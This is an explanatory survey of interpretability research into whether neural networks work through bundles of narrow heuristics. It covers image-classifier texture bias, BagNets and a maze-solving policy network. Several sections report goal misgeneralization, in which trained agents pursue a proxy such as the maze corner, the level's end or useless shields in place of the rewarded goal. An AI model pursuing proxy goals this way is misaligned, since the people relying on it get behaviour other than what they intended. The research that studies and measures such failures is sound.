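# Evidence that trained neural networks work through bundles of context-dependent heuristics

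## What the claim says and how it is tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Such networks sort photographs, play chess and, as large language models, write text. An automatic training process sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large network, so nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Researchers have therefore examined the inner workings of finished networks to find out what rules the weights amount to. In several cases they found many narrow rules, each active in some situations, rather than the single algorithm or the pursuit of a single goal that one might have expected.

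A heuristic is a rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction. It helps in some situations but is not guaranteed to be right. Someone adding 97 and 104 might think "both numbers are near 100, so the answer is near 200" and also "a 7 and a 4 give a last digit of 1". Neither rule gives the sum alone, but together they point to 201. A bundle of heuristics (some authors say "bag") is a set of many such rules that jointly determine the output. A general algorithm, such as the column addition taught in schools, is a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task, including inputs never seen before.

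### Why training leaves the procedure open

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and measures how far the output is from the label. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to shrink the error, and moves each weight slightly that way. After many repetitions, the outputs are mostly right. In reinforcement learning, the network is trained with numerical rewards for some results instead of correct answers to copy. A policy network takes in a situation and gives a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to reward.

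Training scores a network only on its outputs, whatever procedure produces them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two complete settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still give different outputs on other data. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Because of these biases, the choice of procedure is not arbitrary. Barez and colleagues report that networks usually pick up the simple statistical regularities in their data before the complex ones, which would favour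 simple rules at least early in training.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed, with cases from medical imaging, language processing and other fields, that a single training pipeline can produce many models that do equally well on held-out tests but behave very differently in deployment. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of 30 small networks trained to track whether a string of binary digits had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This shows that networks with perfect accuracy can differ in internal layout. It does not prove that they run different algorithms, since one algorithm could be spread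 over two units or four.

### The idealized agent

The usual foil for a bundle of heuristics is the agent of decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists what such an agent needs: a utility function, which gives every outcome a number; a probability function, which gives every event a degree of belief; and a rule for combining them. If an action may lead to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

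EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. The same utility function serves in every situation. New information changes the probabilities and leaves the utilities alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether utility is a real quantity inside the agent, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. The second view draws on representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, those preferences rank options by the expected value of some utility function. One such axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms constrain only the pattern of choices, not the mechanism that produces them, so a system could choose exactly as the ideal agent would without ever computing an expected utility.

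### A robot and a lit corridor

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in several warehouses. Its only reward is 1 for each parcel it brings to the depot. In every warehouse, the depot is at the end of the only lit corridor, and wherever a red door blocks the way, a right turn leads towards the depot.

Training might produce a depot-seeker, a policy that reads the signs on the walls, keeps an estimate of where the depot is and picks the movement most likely to get there. At a junction where the signs make it 90% likely that the depot lies to the left, going left has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and going right has 0.1, so the robot goes left. Training might equally well produce a light-follower, which has no estimate of the depot's position and only two rules: move towards the brighter side, and turn right at a red door. In the training warehouses both policies take the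 same routes and earn the same reward, so the reward does not show which one training has produced.

If someone moves the lamps to a corridor that ends in a blank wall but leaves the depot and the signs in place, the depot-seeker reaches the depot in the dark, while the light-follower drives to the wall.

Real agents have made the same kind of mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, because the two were closely correlated in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. Shields destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed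 every monster and then kept gathering the now useless shields, collecting fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

### Three claims that often run together

One might draw three conclusions from the trip to the blank wall. The *behavioural claim* is that what the system pursues changes with features of the situation that should not matter, in this case the position of the lamps. The *mechanism claim* is that several separable parts, each triggered by a narrow set of conditions, produce the output. The *agency claim* is that no single goal explains all of the system's behaviour.

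Moving the lamps gives good evidence for the behavioural claim, but not yet for separable parts. A robot with one goal and one procedure, which plans its route as carefully as the depot-seeker but falsely believes that light marks the depot, would also drive to the wall. So would a planner whose only goal is to reach the brightest spot in the building. Further tests can rule out some of these alternatives. For example, with the depot in plain view, the robot with the false belief would change course and the light-follower would not. But after any finite set of tests, some different procedures will still predict the same behaviour in every test tried.

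The mechanism claim does not establish the agency claim either. Suppose the engineers open up another robot and find forty separate parts, for things such as signs, ramps, doors and a low battery, which together bring it to the depot from any starting point, wherever the lamps hang. The mechanism claim is true of this robot, yet "it goes to the depot" predicts its whole route every time. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal when it amounts to doing a certain task well in a certain setting. This definition requires no inner representation of the goal, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. To support the agency claim, one would have to show that every reasonably simple goal fails to predict the system's behaviour across a wide range of situations. The goals must be simple because a goal with enough exceptions ("the light, except at red doors,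 and then the right-hand side") can fit any behaviour.

Each finding bears on some of these claims more than others. A maze agent was drawn both to a piece of cheese and to the corner where cheese lay in training, which is mainly a finding about behaviour. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic through many narrow rules. That finding is about mechanism and has little bearing on goals.

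### Looking inside a network

Testing the mechanism claim requires access to the network's internal workings. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers with full access can read or overwrite any of them. They usually want to find the circuit for a task, which is the subset of the network's parts that performs the task.

The crudest tool is ablation, which means switching off part of the network by overwriting its activations with zero or with their average over many inputs, then measuring how far performance falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. A fall in performance shows that the network depended on the part, but not what the part does. For example, switching off the robot's camera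 would stop both the light-follower and the depot-seeker. If performance holds up, the part may still matter, because in some language models other components take over much of the disabled component's work.

Activation patching, a more selective method, replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda take a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and checks how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher then repeats this for other components. If the answer changes to "Paris", the replaced activation carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The comparison isolates this information because whatever the two sentences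 share, such as being in English, stays constant. For the same reason, it misses any component that treats both inputs alike, however important that component is. The result also holds only for the kinds of input in the experiment.

Patching an activation from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching from a spoiled run into a working one tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can give different results. If part C responds when either A or B does, spoiling only one of them leaves C working, so neither appears necessary, but restoring either one in a spoiled run brings the behaviour back. If C needs both A and B, spoiling either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In a bundle of heuristics, many parts may support the same output, so necessity tests that spoil one part at a time will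 tend to understate the importance of each.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact out of a network's activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each with the fact, fit the classifier on some of them and check its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A probe for the depot's direction would score perfectly on the light-follower in the training warehouses, where the brighter side is the depot's side, and would fail once the lamps moved. Even with the lamps moved, the light-follower's activations might hold a trace of wall signs that the camera caught, and another probe could read the depot's direction from that trace although no later part of the network does.

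Barez and colleagues describe two safeguards. In the first, a control task, researchers fit the same kind of probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy to discount what the probe could have learned by itself. In the second, they intervene on the network by erasing the probe's direction from the activations. If the network's behaviour then gets worse, it was probably using the information, provided that the erasure removed nothing else. If the behaviour doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information.

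The logit lens is used mainly on language models. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a score, or logit, for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same step to activations from a middle layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Repeating this at each layer shows how the answer develops. But middle layers may store information in a format that the last step does not decode correctly. Like a probe, the lens also only observes activations without changing them, so finding a word at a middle layer does not establish that later layers use it.

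Steering changes a network's behaviour by editing its activations, without retraining. A common method is to average the activations over inputs that produce one behaviour, subtract the average over inputs that produce another, and add a multiple of the difference while the network runs. If the robot turns left whenever engineers add the "light on the left" difference, then that direction in the activations can influence its turns, but it is harder to tell whether it normally does. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may disturb several things at once or work through pathways other than those being tested, and that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

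Faithfulness measures how much of a network's performance a proposed circuit reproduces alone. Nikankin and colleagues replace every component outside the circuit with its average activation and compute

F(c) = (P(c) − P(∅)) / (P(M) − P(∅))

where P is the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring answer, c the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every component averaged out. If the whole model scores 1, the circuit 0.9 and the averaged-out model 0.2, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Their circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, reached 0.96, on sums that the model already got right. Such figures depend on method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for one well-known circuit shifted with the way of ablating the rest, and that some ways gave results above 100% or below 0%. A high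 score does not single out one circuit either: the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) turned up several circuits that replicate the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fit the same circuit.

Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the circuit runs one algorithm or a bundle of heuristics, so researchers have to test its parts separately to find out. Switching off the light-follower's unit for red doors would spoil only the routes that have red doors, whereas switching off a component that a robot uses to plan every route would spoil them all.

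## Image classifiers that rely on texture and small patches

Some of the first evidence for the mechanism claim came from image classifiers, networks that estimate how likely each label on a fixed list is to fit a picture. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Its first layers respond to areas a few pixels wide, and each later layer combines results over a wider area.

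Many researchers assumed that an image classifier recognises a car by detecting edges, combining them into parts such as wheels and windows, and then combining the parts into the shape of the whole car. A classifier could also get the label right by adding up small clues, such as tyre tread or the corner of a number plate, without registering how they fit together. On ordinary photographs the two methods usually give the same answer, much as the depot-seeker and the light-follower take the same routes in the training warehouses.

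### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify by shape or by texture, using pictures in which an object's outline and surface point to different labels. They made these pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe a picture in two ways: by which features appear at which place, and by which features tend to appear together anywhere in the picture. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its first description matches that of a cat photograph and its second matches that of a close-up of elephant skin. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's grey, wrinkled surface. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this picture, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

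The full test had 1,280 such pictures, made from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories. The source images were all ones that the four tested networks classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat's shape had at least recognised the same cat in its own fur. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

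shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a later run in which a ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, but 40% of the answers matched neither cue.

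Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 95.9% in people, compared with 42.9% in AlexNet, 31.2% in GoogLeNet, 22.1% in ResNet-50 and 17.2% in VGG-16. People told to ignore the shape and name the texture still gave many shape answers.

To find out where the networks' preference for texture came from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly kept the outlines but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every distortion they tested, none of which was in its training data, though it was less accurate on blurred images. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the stylized images, whereas the retrained one did so for 82.6% of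 ordinary photographs. The retraining started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, however, which makes the second figure less impressive.

### Adding up patches

Networks trained on ordinary photographs may not learn to use shape, because small details are nearly enough to predict the labels. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that these details are nearly enough by building networks that can use nothing else. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with most of the filters shrunk to a single pixel, so each unit before the final averaging receives information from only a small square of the picture.

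A BagNet takes patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide from an image 224 pixels wide and scores each patch separately for each of 1,000 classes. It then averages each class's scores across all the patches and uses the softmax function to convert the averages into probabilities. The averages don't depend on where the patches are, so rearranging the patches would not change the answer.

Take a picture of just four patches, with two possible classes and invented scores:

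| Patch | Bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 5 | 2 |
| Rear wheel | 5 | 2 |
| Saddle | 3 | 0 |
| Grass | −1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **1** |

Softmax gives "bicycle" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Moving the saddle underneath the wheels doesn't change this probability. Replacing the saddle and the grass with two more wheels raises the averages to 5 and 2 and the probability to about 0.95, even though the image now shows only four loose wheels.

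With patches 17 pixels wide, each about 0.6% of the image's area, BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time, matching AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. Geirhos and colleagues measured 70.0% for 9-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On stylized images, the 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% even after training on them, which suggests that stylizing removes most of the local clues.

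The highest-scoring patches show what these clues are. For the tench, a large fish, they were often fingers against a green background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Printed text counted towards "book jacket", and the line where a suit meets a neck counted towards "groom". These heuristics sometimes fail. The model classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the edges of some green cucumber pieces. The exact strength of each clue matters little. When Brendel and Bethge used a threshold to replace every patch score with a 1 or a 0, top-5 accuracy stayed within three or four percentage points of the original for some thresholds.

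### Signs of the same procedure in standard networks

A BagNet is a bundle of heuristics by construction. Its accuracy shows that such a bundle can do well on ImageNet, but standard networks might work differently, because they can combine distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested whether standard networks behave like BagNets.

A classifier that relies on texture and small patches should lose little accuracy when an image's layout is scrambled. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on a set of photographs and 79.4% after a program scrambled their layout while roughly preserving the statistics of local features. People find many of the scrambled versions very hard to recognise. The result covers only VGG-16, because the scrambling method does not work for ResNets, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

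Another mark is that separate changes to a BagNet's input add up. If blank patches score zero in the bicycle example, blanking the front wheel lowers the bicycle average by 1.25, blanking the saddle lowers it by 0.75, and blanking both lowers it by exactly 2. In general, for changes δ₁ to δₙ that are far enough apart,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

where x is the picture and ℓ the score for a class. In a network that checks whether a frame joins the wheels, the two sides would differ. Brendel and Bethge computed both sides for several standard networks and measured how closely they correlated. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. The interactions grew stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

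They also blanked out the hundred small squares, about 13% of the picture, that mattered most to a BagNet. This lowered a standard ResNet-50's average probability for its leading label to between 0.26 and 0.29. Four methods that pick the squares by examining the ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. The parts of a picture that matter to a BagNet therefore matter to a ResNet-50 too, although the ResNet-50 may combine them differently. Together, the tests suggest that VGG-16 is close to a bundle of patch heuristics and that the deeper networks only partly resemble one.

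### The part played by training data

Hermann and colleagues traced much of the texture bias to the routine practice of training on random cut-outs of each photograph, which adds variety to the data set. Some cut-outs are as small as 8% of the photograph's area and may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Training on central cut-outs instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, together with larger cut-outs and longer training, raised it to 62.2% without any repainted pictures, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

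The convolutional design does not prevent networks from learning to recognize shape. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a large letter made of many copies of a small one, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

Even networks that usually classify cue-conflict pictures by texture carry usable information about shape through most of their layers, and the last layers discard part of it. Probes on the final convolutional stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 identified the shape in these pictures 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, probes identified shape more accurately (77.9%) than texture (65.6%). Accuracy for shape then fell in the layers that turn these activations into a label.

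### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test skews the results. The transferred texture fills the background as well as the object, so more of the image supports the texture label. It also carries colours and pieces of outline with it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

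Their larger objection is that the cue that prevails when cues conflict may differ from the one a network depends on when they don't. Similarly, a viewer of a dubbed film identifies the actor by the face, but might recognize the actor's voice on the radio. Cue-conflict tests measure arbitration, meaning whatever decides which heuristic prevails when several give different answers. Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by weakening one kind of feature and recording how much accuracy remained. This is a form of ablation, applied to the image instead of the network.

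The study used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles breaks up its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges weakens texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people, who chose from written category names, and twelve networks classified the altered photographs. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that some of them kept. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

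| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 79.5% of its accuracy under smoothing but only 27.6% under the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Some of the gap may come from how the images were altered, though. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges at the seams.

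Much of the remaining dispute is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crammed with bottles as a "bottle texture", local outlines included, so Burgert and colleagues can classify as local shape some of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture. Both designs support the conclusion that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends on small-scale detail far more than people do. BagNets are consistent with this conclusion too. The tiles of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel window would straddle a seam, and shuffling the tiles would also ruin the clues a BagNet uses.

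Training strongly affects how much convolutional networks favour texture, so the preference is not inherent to them. Geirhos and colleagues themselves attributed it to the training data, and in the table modern training more than doubles the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 keeps under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The subject matter of the images also has an effect. When Burgert and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on everyday, medical and aerial images, the medical ones depended most on colour and the aerial ones most on texture. But EfficientNet's 24.0% suggests that a network's design still has some influence.

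### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Large models have moved towards the human score on the cue-conflict test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to human shape bias up to that time, using a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others, however far apart they are. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Their shape bias on multiple-choice questions ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 96% for people. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations before the ones in use in late 2026.

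Gavrikov and colleagues also changed the score by rewording the question, in one case to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. Such a model can evidently still use both cues, and a sentence in the prompt can affect which one it relies on more.

A higher shape-bias score does not necessarily mean that a network uses shape better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They built a test from pictures that each contain only one cue, and scored models by how high the right label ranked among all possible labels. A standard ResNet-50 was almost exactly balanced on this test, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 under cue conflict. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape.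 The test measures how well a network can use each cue separately, but not which cue it follows when the two conflict.

Unlike these tests, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) isolates the ability to use the arrangement of parts, which BagNets lack. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 81 tries. BagNets scored near that level. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6% of the pairs, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with text, got 77.8%, although the two have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. Training on stylized images,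 which greatly increases shape bias, made little or no difference to scores on this test.

Doshi and colleagues then restricted which patches could exchange information in a DINOv2 model that had scored 61.1%. The score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with its close neighbours, especially when they applied this restriction in the middle layers. It barely changed when each patch could exchange information only with distant patches. This is good evidence that some recent classifiers combine widely separated parts of a picture, which an average of patch scores cannot do. It does not show that they use a general algorithm for recognising objects, since a rule about how distant parts fit together can itself be a heuristic.

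Other work fits this trend. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* found that models trained on more data tended more strongly to join fragments of an outline. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes for which side of an edge belongs to the object responded to whether a region was convex or surrounded, but showed no clear response to symmetry. Classifiers are only one kind of evidence on whether scale replaces heuristics with general algorithms.

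### What a classifier can contribute to a question about agents

A classifier gives one answer for each picture, and that answer has no effect on the next picture. There is therefore no outcome that it could reach by different routes, so the agency claim hardly applies to it. Calling "the right label" its goal would describe a shape-based and a texture-based classifier equally well and would not help predict the mistakes of either.

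An agent's policy network that reads camera images has the same form as an image classifier, but with actions in place of labels. BagNets make it plausible that such a network could choose most of its actions by adding up local clues, even in a task that seems to require a view of the whole scene. The work on training data suggests that the clues it used would depend on which ones were enough in training, as fingers were for identifying the tench.

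Agents make choices in sequence, so their mistakes can accumulate in a way that a classifier's do not. If a task takes twenty correct choices in a row, and an agent gets each one right with a probability of 87.6% (the top-5 accuracy of the best BagNet), it completes the task about 7% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Training might therefore favour a more general procedure in an agent than in a classifier. But many real tasks let an agent recover from a mistake, which weakens this pressure, and only experiments on agents can measure by how much.

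## A maze agent drawn to both the cheese and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes, rewarding it only for reaching the cheese. The training mazes had random layouts, but the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of test to the researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019.

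Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*: in a new setting, an agent keeps the abilities it learned but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. A mouse that got stuck in dead ends would have shown a loss of ability instead. To separate the two cases, they compare two ways of accounting for a route τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

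For each possible goal R, the first sum multiplies the probability that something pursuing R would follow this route by η(R), the prior plausibility of R. The second sum does the same for "devices" d, which are fixed policies that pursue no goal. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its routes have a higher p_agt than p_dev on average. The sums are computed separately for each route, so one route may count as goal-directed because it leads to the cheese and another because it leads to the corner. A policy can thus meet the definition even if no single goal explains all its routes, so goal misgeneralization alone does not settle the agency claim.

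In another version of the game, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. As with the cue-conflict pictures, the training data did not determine which feature mattered.

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Networks trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers were surprised that the networks still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although a mouse that simply went to the corner would often have missed the cheese even in training.

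In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of the four moves and to staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. In training it learned to reach the cheese almost every time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes to neither.

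### What shard theory predicted

The team wanted to test *shard theory*, which Alex Turner, the study's supervisor, had developed with Quintin Pope, at first as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit them. These thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning in general.

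In the training mazes, moves that led to the cheese usually also led towards the top right corner. The theory therefore suggests that training would strengthen several drives, each most active in situations like those where it had earned reward. The cheese should attract the mouse most when it is near both the mouse and the corner. The team expected to find at least a cheese goal and a corner goal.

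Before releasing any results, Turner invited readers to make their own forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under the name TurnTrout. Readers had to divide their confidence among three possibilities: a single objective that the network plans over, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than either. One respondent gave the single objective 0.5% and "something weirder" 99%.

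Another respondent, who had already talked with the team, expected the mouse to go to the cheese if it was within about five squares and otherwise to the top right. This respondent also expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance through the maze. These forecasts rested partly on the network being convolutional. Such a network applies the same filters everywhere, so it should easily learn to "go to the cheese when it is near". Evidence that nearby cheese attracts the mouse more strongly therefore fits both shard theory and this simpler reasoning about convolutional networks.

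### Predicting which way the mouse will go

Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right equally often.

To do better, they used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a maze's features into a probability. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. An increase in any of them made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The table shows how accuracy changed when they left out one distance at a time.

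| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Straight-line distances matter here because the simplest agents with fixed goals would ignore them. Suppose a mouse assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by the number of steps to reach it. Every maze in the study has exactly one shortest path between any two squares, so the mouse needs only the two path lengths to choose. Reducing the straight-line distance to the cheese without changing the path length should not affect its choice.

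Mini and colleagues report that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese predicts the choice, even after they control for path length. They interpret this to mean that seeing nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking. The evidence for this effect is weak, however, because the two distances have a correlation of 0.886 and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a separate write-up of these statistics, the team reported that leaving it out did not lower accuracy on a second batch of 10,000 runs, and also described its support for the effect as weak.

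The other two distances have better support. The team tested thirteen networks, trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. A longer path to the cheese and a greater distance from the cheese to the corner made cheese-seeking less likely in all thirteen, while a greater straight-line distance to the decision square did so in only nine. When the team edited individual mazes to lengthen the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances fixed, the policy also became much less likely to go to the cheese.

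The effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner is harder to reconcile with two fixed goals, but a different utility function might account for it. The team proposed one in which the mouse gains a little utility each turn for being close to the top right and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts future utility, and acts as if the game continues after it reaches the cheese. Cheese near the corner would then have a higher value. The team doubted that this function would hold up under detailed testing, but thought it was worth trying. The regression therefore counts against the simplest account based on fixed goals, but doesn't rule out every reasonably simple goal.

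The regression on the three distances also mispredicts 17.6% of the outcomes. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the policy picks its moves at random from the probabilities it computes, so even a perfect description of the policy would miss some runs. The rest could come from features missing from the regression, or from distances that combine in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

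### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In channel 55, the positive values appear where the cheese is, and they move when someone moves the cheese. Mini and colleagues looked through pictures of all the channels and found eleven that behave this way.

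To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the replacement came from a maze with cheese elsewhere, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

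The 11% shows that the channels carry more than the position of the cheese, or that they do not represent it in the same way in every maze. A second measurement supports this. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, patching the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese lay at random places and by 0.88% when it lay in the same place. Patching eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Changing the cheese's position therefore increased the effect only for the channels said to track it, but those channels also affected behaviour more than the others when the position stayed the same. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked out channels with large effects.

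### Steering the mouse by hand

If the eleven channels direct the mouse towards the cheese, writing a false position into them should send it somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. In many mazes the mouse then ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. In others it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

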